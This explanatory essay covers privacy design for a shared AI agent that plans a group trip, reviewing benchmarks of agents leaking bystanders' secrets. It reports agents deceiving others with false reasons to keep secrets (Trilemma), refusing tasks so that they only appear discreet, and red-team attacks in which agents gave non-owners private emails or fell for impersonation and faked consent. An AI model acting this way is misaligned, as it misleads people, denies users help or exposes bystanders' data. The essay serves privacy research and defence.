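To delete everything about Ben, an agent has to know which memories are about him. The obvious way is to label each memory with his name and its topic. Those labels would also make it possible to list every memory marked "Ben" and "health", which is effectively a medical file on him and would be more useful to an intruder than 2,000 unsorted messages.

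The labels may also be wrong. Chen and colleagues report that assistants in group conversations sometimes attribute information to the wrong person. If the agent recorded Ben's epilepsy under Chloe's name, a request to delete Ben's data would miss it, and the record would wrongly show that Chloe has epilepsy. Better tests of attribution would help. Yang, Lai and colleagues write in *GroupMemBench* that existing benchmarks for agent memory are built around a single user.

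Deleting the agent's memory of Ben's epilepsy may not be enough if the agent can still read the chat. It might later find Ana's old question about whether Ben had had a seizure and learn about his epilepsy again. An instruction never to remember Ben's epilepsy would prevent this, but it would also record that he has the condition.

Labeling memories by source instead of by person is part of the solution. The agent could record that a summary came from messages 417 and 902, without recording who wrote them or what they were about. When a member deletes message 417, the agent would delete everything it made from that message. The chat already shows who wrote each message, so these labels reveal little new information.

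This wouldn't help the absent sister, because she wrote none of the messages. Memories about her would have to be labeled with her name to be found. She would be better off if the agent stored nothing about people outside the chat.

A general rule can do the same for Ben. If the agent never stores anyone's health information unless that person asks it to, the rule reveals nothing about him in particular. The friend with the screen reader could still ask the agent to remember how she likes her summaries. The rule would miss some health information, but the group could apply it without listing anyone's conditions.

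### Expiry, memory for one trip and no memory

Limiting how long the agent keeps memories would make individual deletion requests less important. Suppose the trip is three months away and involves several bookings. The friends could let memories expire after 30 days, keep them until the trip is over, or have the agent start each task with no memory of earlier ones.

| Situation | 30-day expiry | Memory for one trip | No memory |
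|---|---|---|---|
| Ana changes a hotel booking after six weeks | The agent has lost the earlier details | The agent still has them | The agent reads the chat again |
| Ben deletes his message from the chat | A copy may last up to 30 days | A copy may last until the trip ends | The next request won't find it |
| The group plans another trip next year | The agent has forgotten everyone's needs | The agent has forgotten everyone's needs | The agent finds them if they are still in the chat |

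An expiry date is easy to explain, but it has to count from the original message. Under a 30-day limit, if the agent summarises a message on day 29 and the summary gets its own 30 days, the information lasts until day 59. Summarising it again on day 58 could extend that to day 88, and further summaries could keep it indefinitely. The summary should instead expire with the oldest message it draws on, even though the agent may then forget something it still needs.

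The friends are using the agent for one trip, so it makes sense to limit its memory to that trip. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a workspace that keeps task settings, code and finished work, but never the conversation or a log of the agent's actions. For the trip, it might keep the dates, bookings and itinerary. Some personal information would remain, since the flight search could still exclude night flights, but the agent would have far less to delete afterwards. Somebody also has to decide when the trip is over. With a fixed deletion date, such as two weeks after the return flight, Ana wouldn't have to remember to end it.

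Keeping each trip's memory separate also limits who can benefit from it later. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a study of an agent in workplace teams, one participant worried that what the agent learned in a space of 20 people might reach a space of 1,500. If one of the eight friends uses the same agent in a large sports club, what it learned about Ben's needs shouldn't be available there.

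Keeping information separate can make a task harder to complete. *CoMemBench* (2026) compared software workers that shared all their context with workers that passed on only what a task required. Full sharing raised success on coding tasks from 0% to 16%, but the score for keeping information separate fell from 89.4 to 71.9. Planning a holiday probably needs less sharing than writing software, and the friends can repeat anything the agent has lost.

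An agent without memory gives Ben the most control after it has read his message, because if he deletes the message from the chat, no later request will include it. But the agent may have to reread the chat for every request. If Ana makes 30 requests and the agent reads all 2,200 messages each time, it processes 66,000 messages instead of 2,200, and Ben's message goes to the provider 30 times. A narrow search would reduce this considerably. The provider may also log each request, so a product that advertises "no memory" should state how long the provider keeps those logs and whether it trains on them.

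## What the agent reveals to the group and to outsiders

Suppose Ana's agent remembers Ben's message about his epilepsy. Whenever it writes to Ana, the group or a hotel, it has to decide whether to mention his epilepsy. Researchers have tested how well agents make such decisions, mostly with simulated people. Agents often disclose things they should keep private and also withhold things that people need.

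### One message with many readers

An agent posting in a group chat has to consider everyone who will read the message, rather than one person as in a private chat. Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *MuPPET*, describe this as a grid of N recipients by K private facts, in which a single inappropriate pairing of recipient and fact is enough for a leak.

If Ana's agent knows three private facts about her and posts to her seven friends, it has to judge whether each friend may learn each fact, which makes 21 judgments. In a team of 20, with 19 people besides Ana, it has to make 57. An agent that got each judgment wrong 1% of the time, independently, would make at least one mistake 19% of the time among the friends and 44% of the time in the team. Mistakes about the same fact are probably related, so the risk should grow more slowly than these figures suggest. The agent can also simplify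 the problem by checking, for each fact, whether anyone in the chat shouldn't learn it, but it still has to keep track of who is there and what they already know.

For their test, Ruzzetti and colleagues sorted fictional workers into 11 teams of 20 and chose one person in each team as the agent's user. The agent gets notes from that user's earlier conversations, which mix private details with practical needs. It then reads a group discussion that ends with a question to the agent about something like scheduling or travel. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the 562 discussions from situations the researchers prepared by hand.

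For example, the notes might reveal that the user has a chronic illness and wants to avoid extra work. A good answer turns down the extra work without mentioning the illness. Another language model grades the answers. An answer counts as a leak if it states or strongly implies a private detail. It counts as useful if it draws on at least one of the user's needs or preferences, which is a fairly low standard.

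In one comparison, the models answered the same questions under two conditions. In the one-to-one condition, only the person asking would see the answer, and a note told the model not to discuss the sensitive information with that person. In the group condition, everyone would see the answer, and the note listed who shouldn't learn the information.

| Model | Leaks one-to-one | Leaks in a group | Change in percentage points |
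|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.88% | 23.46% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.22% | 26.71% | +12.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.99% | 63.35% | +22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.68% | 57.14% | +11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.50% | 60.87% | −1.6 |

Of the seven models tested, only Llama 3.1 8B leaked less in a group, and only slightly. Most of these percentages fit a sample of about 162 conversations, not all 562, so Llama's small decrease could easily be chance. The increases for Gemini and GPT-5.5 are much larger. The experiment had only these two conditions, so it doesn't show whether a chat of eight is nearly as risky as a team of 20.

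In the main test, the models got no note about what to keep private and had to work it out for themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked private information in 39.14% of conversations and GPT-5.5 in 49.02%.

Ruzzetti and colleagues also looked for the causes of the leaks by asking the models simpler questions about 200 of the conversations, such as who was taking part and who already knew the secret. The Llama models often lost track of the participants. The strongest models rarely did, but they either misjudged what was suitable for the whole group or answered all the simpler questions correctly and leaked the secret anyway. Better knowledge of social norms would not fix the last kind of leak.

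All the secrets in this test belong to the agent's own user. The test therefore checks whether Ana's agent would tell the group about Ana's debts, but gives little evidence of whether it would tell them about Ben's epilepsy. An agent trained mainly to serve Ana might protect Ben less carefully. The test also covers only workplaces, where norms are stricter and more explicit than among friends.

### Noticing whose information it is

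IDP-Bench, by Hussain and colleagues, comes closer to Ben's situation. Similar tests usually describe a disclosure using the five parameters of contextual integrity. IDP-Bench adds a list of secondary subjects, the other people the information concerns, and an explanation of how sharing it would affect them. If Ana forwarded a message in which Ben discusses Chloe's new job, Ben might be the primary subject and Chloe a secondary one.

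The benchmark has 97 short stories about things like group chats, shared photos and contact lists. A model reads six sentences of each story and a vague request to share something. It does not see a seventh sentence, which states what the sharing would reveal about the secondary subjects. The model must then say who is involved, whether the information belongs to several people, and whether sharing it would be appropriate.

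Six of the eight models recognised shared ownership more than 90% of the time. The models named the secondary subjects less often, with Llama 3.1 70B at about 80% and the other seven at about 74% or less. The two largest Qwen models correctly judged sharing to be inappropriate in 91% to 96% of cases, even though they named the secondary subjects in only 61% to 73%.

General caution could produce the same pattern. In every story, the information belongs to several people and sharing it is wrong, so a model that always answered "yes" to the ownership question and "no" to the sharing question would get a perfect score on both. The benchmark therefore can't detect needless withholding. It also tests only older open models, which answer questions about sharing but are given nothing to send.

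The difficulty with secondary subjects still suggests that an agent may fail to protect the absent sister's privacy. When summarising the chat, it might leave out Ben's health but include her divorce, because it treats the message as news about the friend who wrote it.

Giving an agent more information about the people present can make it less discreet. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) tested shared agents in 3D virtual worlds. Access to several users' profiles helped the agents connect what they said to the right person, but they also used more information that nobody had revealed in the shared conversation. ChatGPT's group chats avoided this by not using members' personal memories.

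### Facts that look relevant

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about bystanders. It studies teams that share a system of agents, using a benchmark of 265 scenarios in areas such as healthcare, public administration and information technology. Labels on each fact show whether the task requires it and who may know it. Every task has a correct solution that reveals nothing inappropriate, so any conflict between privacy and usefulness comes from the agents.

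In one task, an agent decides whether a patient can leave hospital. If the doctor reports that the patient is unstable, the patient stays, and the agent needs no other information. If the patient is stable, the agent also needs to know about mobility and support at home. In a scheduling task, the agent may need to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the employee has a medical appointment.

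Gupta and colleagues compared several arrangements. In one, a single agent had access to all the information. In another, each person had an agent with access only to that person's information, and it had to request the rest from the other agents. All the agents had strict privacy instructions.

| Model | Passed on inappropriate facts | Included needed facts | Completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
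| **One agent sees everything** | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 98.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 90.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 97.0% | 73.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 97.9% | 78.5% |
| **Each person has an agent** | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.4% | 67.5% | 71.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 69.4% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.2% | 53.9% | 59.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 19.7% | 55.4% | 57.8% |

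Separate agents passed on fewer inappropriate facts, but mostly because they shared less information overall. GPT-5.6 Sol missed nearly half of the information it needed. With separate Claude Fable 5.1 agents, 10.2% of the facts that a person wasn't supposed to know still reached that person's agent. In a further test with GPT-5.6 Sol, adding memory made such leaks more common.

Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it came out in any run, so the leak rate for a single run is lower than the one they report. They also counted facts that an agent passed to the stage where it made its decision, even if the final answer didn't mention them. People who checked some of the labels agreed with them 86.5% of the time on what was appropriate and 80.6% of the time on who could know it, so some apparent errors are cases where reasonable people disagree.

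For the trip, the types of facts that leaked matter more than the overall rates. When GPT-5.6 Sol saw everything, it passed on only 0.2% of personal facts that had nothing to do with the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to something it needed and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but shouldn't have affected the decision.

An agent booking a hotel is therefore unlikely to bring up the sister's divorce. But agents do badly with sentences that combine a need with a private reason, such as "Ben needs a day flight because he has epilepsy." In one of the tasks, violations fell substantially when the researchers supplied a version of the needed fact without the private detail and also marked what was private. As they point out, this requires somebody to know beforehand what is appropriate. Ben often knows, and can write "day flights only" himself.

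### Discretion and refusal

An agent can appear discreet because it does very little. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 agents that operate a computer, and separated those that left out private details from those that refused to act. GPT-5.4 refused 41.9% of the scenarios, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused 1.7%. If an agent with GPT-5.4's refusal rate leaked private details in 20% of all scenarios, it would have leaked them in 34% of those it attempted, which is the figure that matters to someone who relies on it.

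Once the researchers accounted for refusals, Claude Opus 4.7 was among the most discreet agents, though several others were more useful. The two most useful, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, ranked at the bottom for discretion. Refusing to help is hardly a good alternative, since Ana's agent protects nobody by refusing to tell the hotel how many people are coming.

*VoxPrivacy* (2026), a test of voice assistants, also distinguishes discretion from unhelpfulness. Its judge sorts answers into three groups: reasonable answers that keep a secret, answers that reveal or hint at it, and answers that change the subject or offer only vague support. In one example, the secret is that the speaker's brother is addicted to gambling, so the person it could hurt is not in the conversation.

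To judge both kinds of error, a test needs cases where sharing is right. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, simulated conversations in which one character asks another for personal information such as an address or a bank account number. They varied whether the situation called for the information and whether the person asking was entitled to it. The same distinctions apply if Ben has an agent of his own and books a dive:

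| Who asks about his health | Does the situation call for it? | Is that person entitled to it? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger in a forum about flights | No | No | Withhold |
| A diving doctor in the same forum | No | Not there | Withhold |
| The diving company's marketing team | Yes, the dive does | No | Withhold |
| The instructor responsible for his safety | Yes | Yes | Share |

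The characters played by Gemini 2.5 Flash always withheld information when the situation didn't call for it and the person asking had no relevant role, and always shared it when the need was real and the right person asked. They did worse when the need was real but the wrong person asked. That person was deliberately trying to get the information, which made these cases harder than an innocent mistake. Still, the result resembles the one from *PiSAs*. Agents seem to recognise that information is relevant more reliably than they work out who should have it.

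### When others have already shared

People in group chats often respond to one confession with another. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) looked for a similar pattern among 2,533 simulated agents on a discussion site. Each agent belonged to a fictional person and had a profile of about 97 facts about that person. The agents wrote about 111,000 posts and replies over 25 simulated days.

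Agents disclosed private information in 12.8% of replies when the previous reply had done so, but in only 1.6% when it hadn't. Priyanshu and colleagues call this social contagion, but the topic of a thread could also produce the pattern. Leak rates ranged from under 2% in some communities to over 16% in the introductions community, where successive agents would probably give personal details even if they didn't influence each other. Comparing replies within the same community would be a better test.

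In a second experiment, the researchers put one agent at a time into a fixed copy of the site, often with planted posts in which other agents talked freely about their people. Instructions to keep private information private reduced the number of GPT-5 posts that leaked it by 79%, from 2,296 to 482, but reduced GPT-4o's by only 20%, from 2,624 to 2,102. The automated judge only approximated what was appropriate to disclose, and Priyanshu and colleagues treat their counts as upper bounds.

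If contagion does occur, it would be a problem for the trip. Suppose three friends mention health conditions while discussing activities, and Ana's agent adds that Ben has epilepsy. A person who joins in usually reveals a secret of their own, but an agent can only reveal other people's. The friends' decision to share their own conditions doesn't give the agent permission to share Ben's.

### Giving a reason without giving away the secret

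Even an agent that keeps a secret may have to explain what it did. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a workplace in which personal agents assign their employees to two projects. Two employees have each told colleagues in confidence that they won't work with a certain man because he has harassed people. One of these two employees has to be on his project, and another agent keeps asking for reasons.

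An agent in this position can reveal the secret, give a false or misleading reason, refuse to explain, or give in and accept the project. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% of agents using open models disclosed that their employee wanted to avoid the man. The share fell to 29% with a general instruction not to reveal or hint at private matters, and to 1% with a stronger, more specific one.

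Agents were often dishonest in order to be discreet. Under the general instruction, 135 of 140 agents tried to avoid the man, and 107 of those misled the others, although nobody had told them to deceive. Some made false claims about their employee's skills or schedule, while others presented a true but minor consideration as the real reason. Most runs also ended without a valid assignment because neither agent conceded.

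Taraz and colleagues deliberately removed the easy ways to avoid lying, so these rates don't show how often agents lie in ordinary planning. But a milder version of this situation could easily come up among the friends. Suppose Chloe asks why a popular club isn't in the itinerary, and the agent replies that it was fully booked. The reply protects Ben's secret but misleads Chloe, who might find out by checking the club's website.

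If someone asks why the agent chose certain places, "I can't tell you because of someone's health" would be honest, but the others would wonder whose health it was. The agent could instead write, "I chose places that fit everything people have told me, and I don't share individual reasons." If it gave this answer to every such question, including the harmless ones, the answer would reveal very little about any particular choice.

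### What working agents told strangers

Simulations can miss problems that arise when agents have real mailboxes and talk to real people. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make such agents misbehave. The agents used email and Discord, and each had an owner, but other people could write to it too.

Several agents helped people who had no authority over them. One gave someone who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to that person, and then the text of nine of them. Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email, but disclosed the number, along with bank and medical details (all fictional), when asked for the whole email. The same agent later listed a message containing another person's secret. Both agents ran on Kimi K2.5.

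The second case suggests that some agents recognise sensitive requests more readily than sensitive content. For example, Ana's agent might refuse to tell a stranger whether Ben has epilepsy, but then forward a thread where Ben mentions it.

An agent can also reveal that a secret exists. In another case, an agent agreed to keep a non-owner's password secret. It didn't disclose the password, but it let others know there was a secret and later published a long account of the episode. If Ana's agent told the group that Ben had asked it to keep something private, his friends would probably start guessing what it was.

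Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen. Their study can't be used to estimate how often they do, because the software was at an early stage and the participants were trying to break it. The agents resisted some attempts, including one to get their configuration files.

*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) looks for defences against people who try to extract a secret. Its setup resembles Ben's situation, since one person confides in another, whose agent then receives requests for the information. Successful attacks included pretending to be someone else and inventing the consent of the person who had confided. General advice to be careful was a weak defence. A strict sequence of identity checks worked much better, although it didn't stop every attack. So the agent shouldn't release Ben's health information just because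 a message claims "Ben said it's fine". It should get his answer from Ben's own account.

### What the defences cost

Ruzzetti and colleagues tested two ways to reduce how much private information agents leak in groups. One adds privacy instructions of varying strictness. The other, PrivacyChecker, makes the model reason about privacy in explicit steps before it answers. The table gives leaks first and useful answers second.

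| Model | No defence | Strictest instructions | Step-by-step check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.14% / 74.91% | 9.17% / 65.83% | 17.92% / 73.67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.02% / 82.03% | 9.30% / 65.84% | 12.90% / 71.89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.88% / 69.93% | 54.11% / 66.55% | 27.60% / 53.38% |

In every 100 conversations with Gemini, the step-by-step check prevented about 21 leaks and lost only about one useful answer. With GPT-5.5, it prevented 36 leaks and lost ten useful answers. Switching GPT-5.5 to the strictest instructions would prevent about four more leaks but lose six more useful answers, which might be worthwhile for health information but not for travel dates. Both defences also make models produce more text, so answers cost more.

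The small Llama model mostly failed to follow the strict instructions, and the step-by-step check made it much less useful. This is a problem for people who want to keep Ben's message on Ana's own device, because the models that fit there are usually small. Local processing keeps the message from the provider, but the agent may be more likely to reveal it to Ben's friends.

Another defence filters a model's answer after it is written. In *PiSAs*, Gupta and colleagues tested this with a single agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Two filters each cut the share of inappropriate facts passed on from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of needed facts passed on also fell, from 97.0% to 77.9% with the better filter and 74.6% with the other. A small model specially trained to respect privacy norms passed on 76.2% of the inappropriate facts, far more than GPT-5.6 Sol did without a filter.

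Newer models may not solve the problem by themselves. When one agent saw everything, GPT-6 Astra passed on fewer inappropriate facts than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kimi K3 fewer than Kimi K2.5. But Claude Fable 5.1, which completed the most tasks, passed on about twice as many as GPT-6 Astra. *Trilemma* also covers recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, while *MuPPET* stops at GPT-5.5. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and none tested a recent model on a bystander's secret in a chat among friends, which would be the most useful result for Ben.

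### Judgement and fixed rules

*Say Something Else* (2026) argues that fixed filters alone can't protect privacy, because an agent has to work out how much information is enough for its purpose. This applies to a lot of ordinary planning. A rule against mentioning health would stop an agent from requesting a wheelchair for someone who had asked it to. An agent also couldn't learn from any list of forbidden words that it can ask for "day flights only" but shouldn't add "because of his seizures."

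Whether to rely on the agent's judgement depends on how often it is wrong and how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that telling the diving company about Ben's epilepsy against his wishes would be 50 times as bad as asking him an unnecessary question. Asking is then better whenever the agent would be wrong more than 2% of the time. In the main *PiSAs* comparison, which used no filters, the lowest overall leak rate was 9.2%, and rates were much higher for private details attached to something the agent needed. Even if each leaked fact came out in only one of the three runs, 9.2% overall would be about 3% per run. Dividing the filtered agents' rate by three in the same way gives about 2%, which only just reaches the threshold, but the filters also removed useful facts.

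By the same standard, agents can be trusted to leave out personal facts unrelated to the task, since GPT-5.6 Sol shared only 0.2% of those. They can also decide how to word an itinerary or which travel dates to mention to the group. They will make some mistakes, but these will usually be minor and easy to correct.

An agent should always get a bystander's confirmation, through the bystander's own account, before sending their health, money or relationship details to anyone new. If it can't reach them, as with the absent sister, it should leave the details out. The same rule should cover forwarded messages and attachments, because an agent that writes discreetly can still forward an entire thread. The agent also shouldn't invent an explanation to protect a secret, even with good intentions.

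Software outside the model should enforce the confirmation rule where it can, for example by holding back a message to the diving company until Ben approves it. The model could still draft the shortest message that would keep him safe, for him to edit. The model may sometimes miss private information in a draft, so during the trip it would be safer to show Ben every outgoing message that mentions him. He might find that tedious, but there probably won't be many such messages.

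The rule would limit only what the agent sends. If Ben has a seizure, Ana can still tell the paramedics herself without waiting for software approval.
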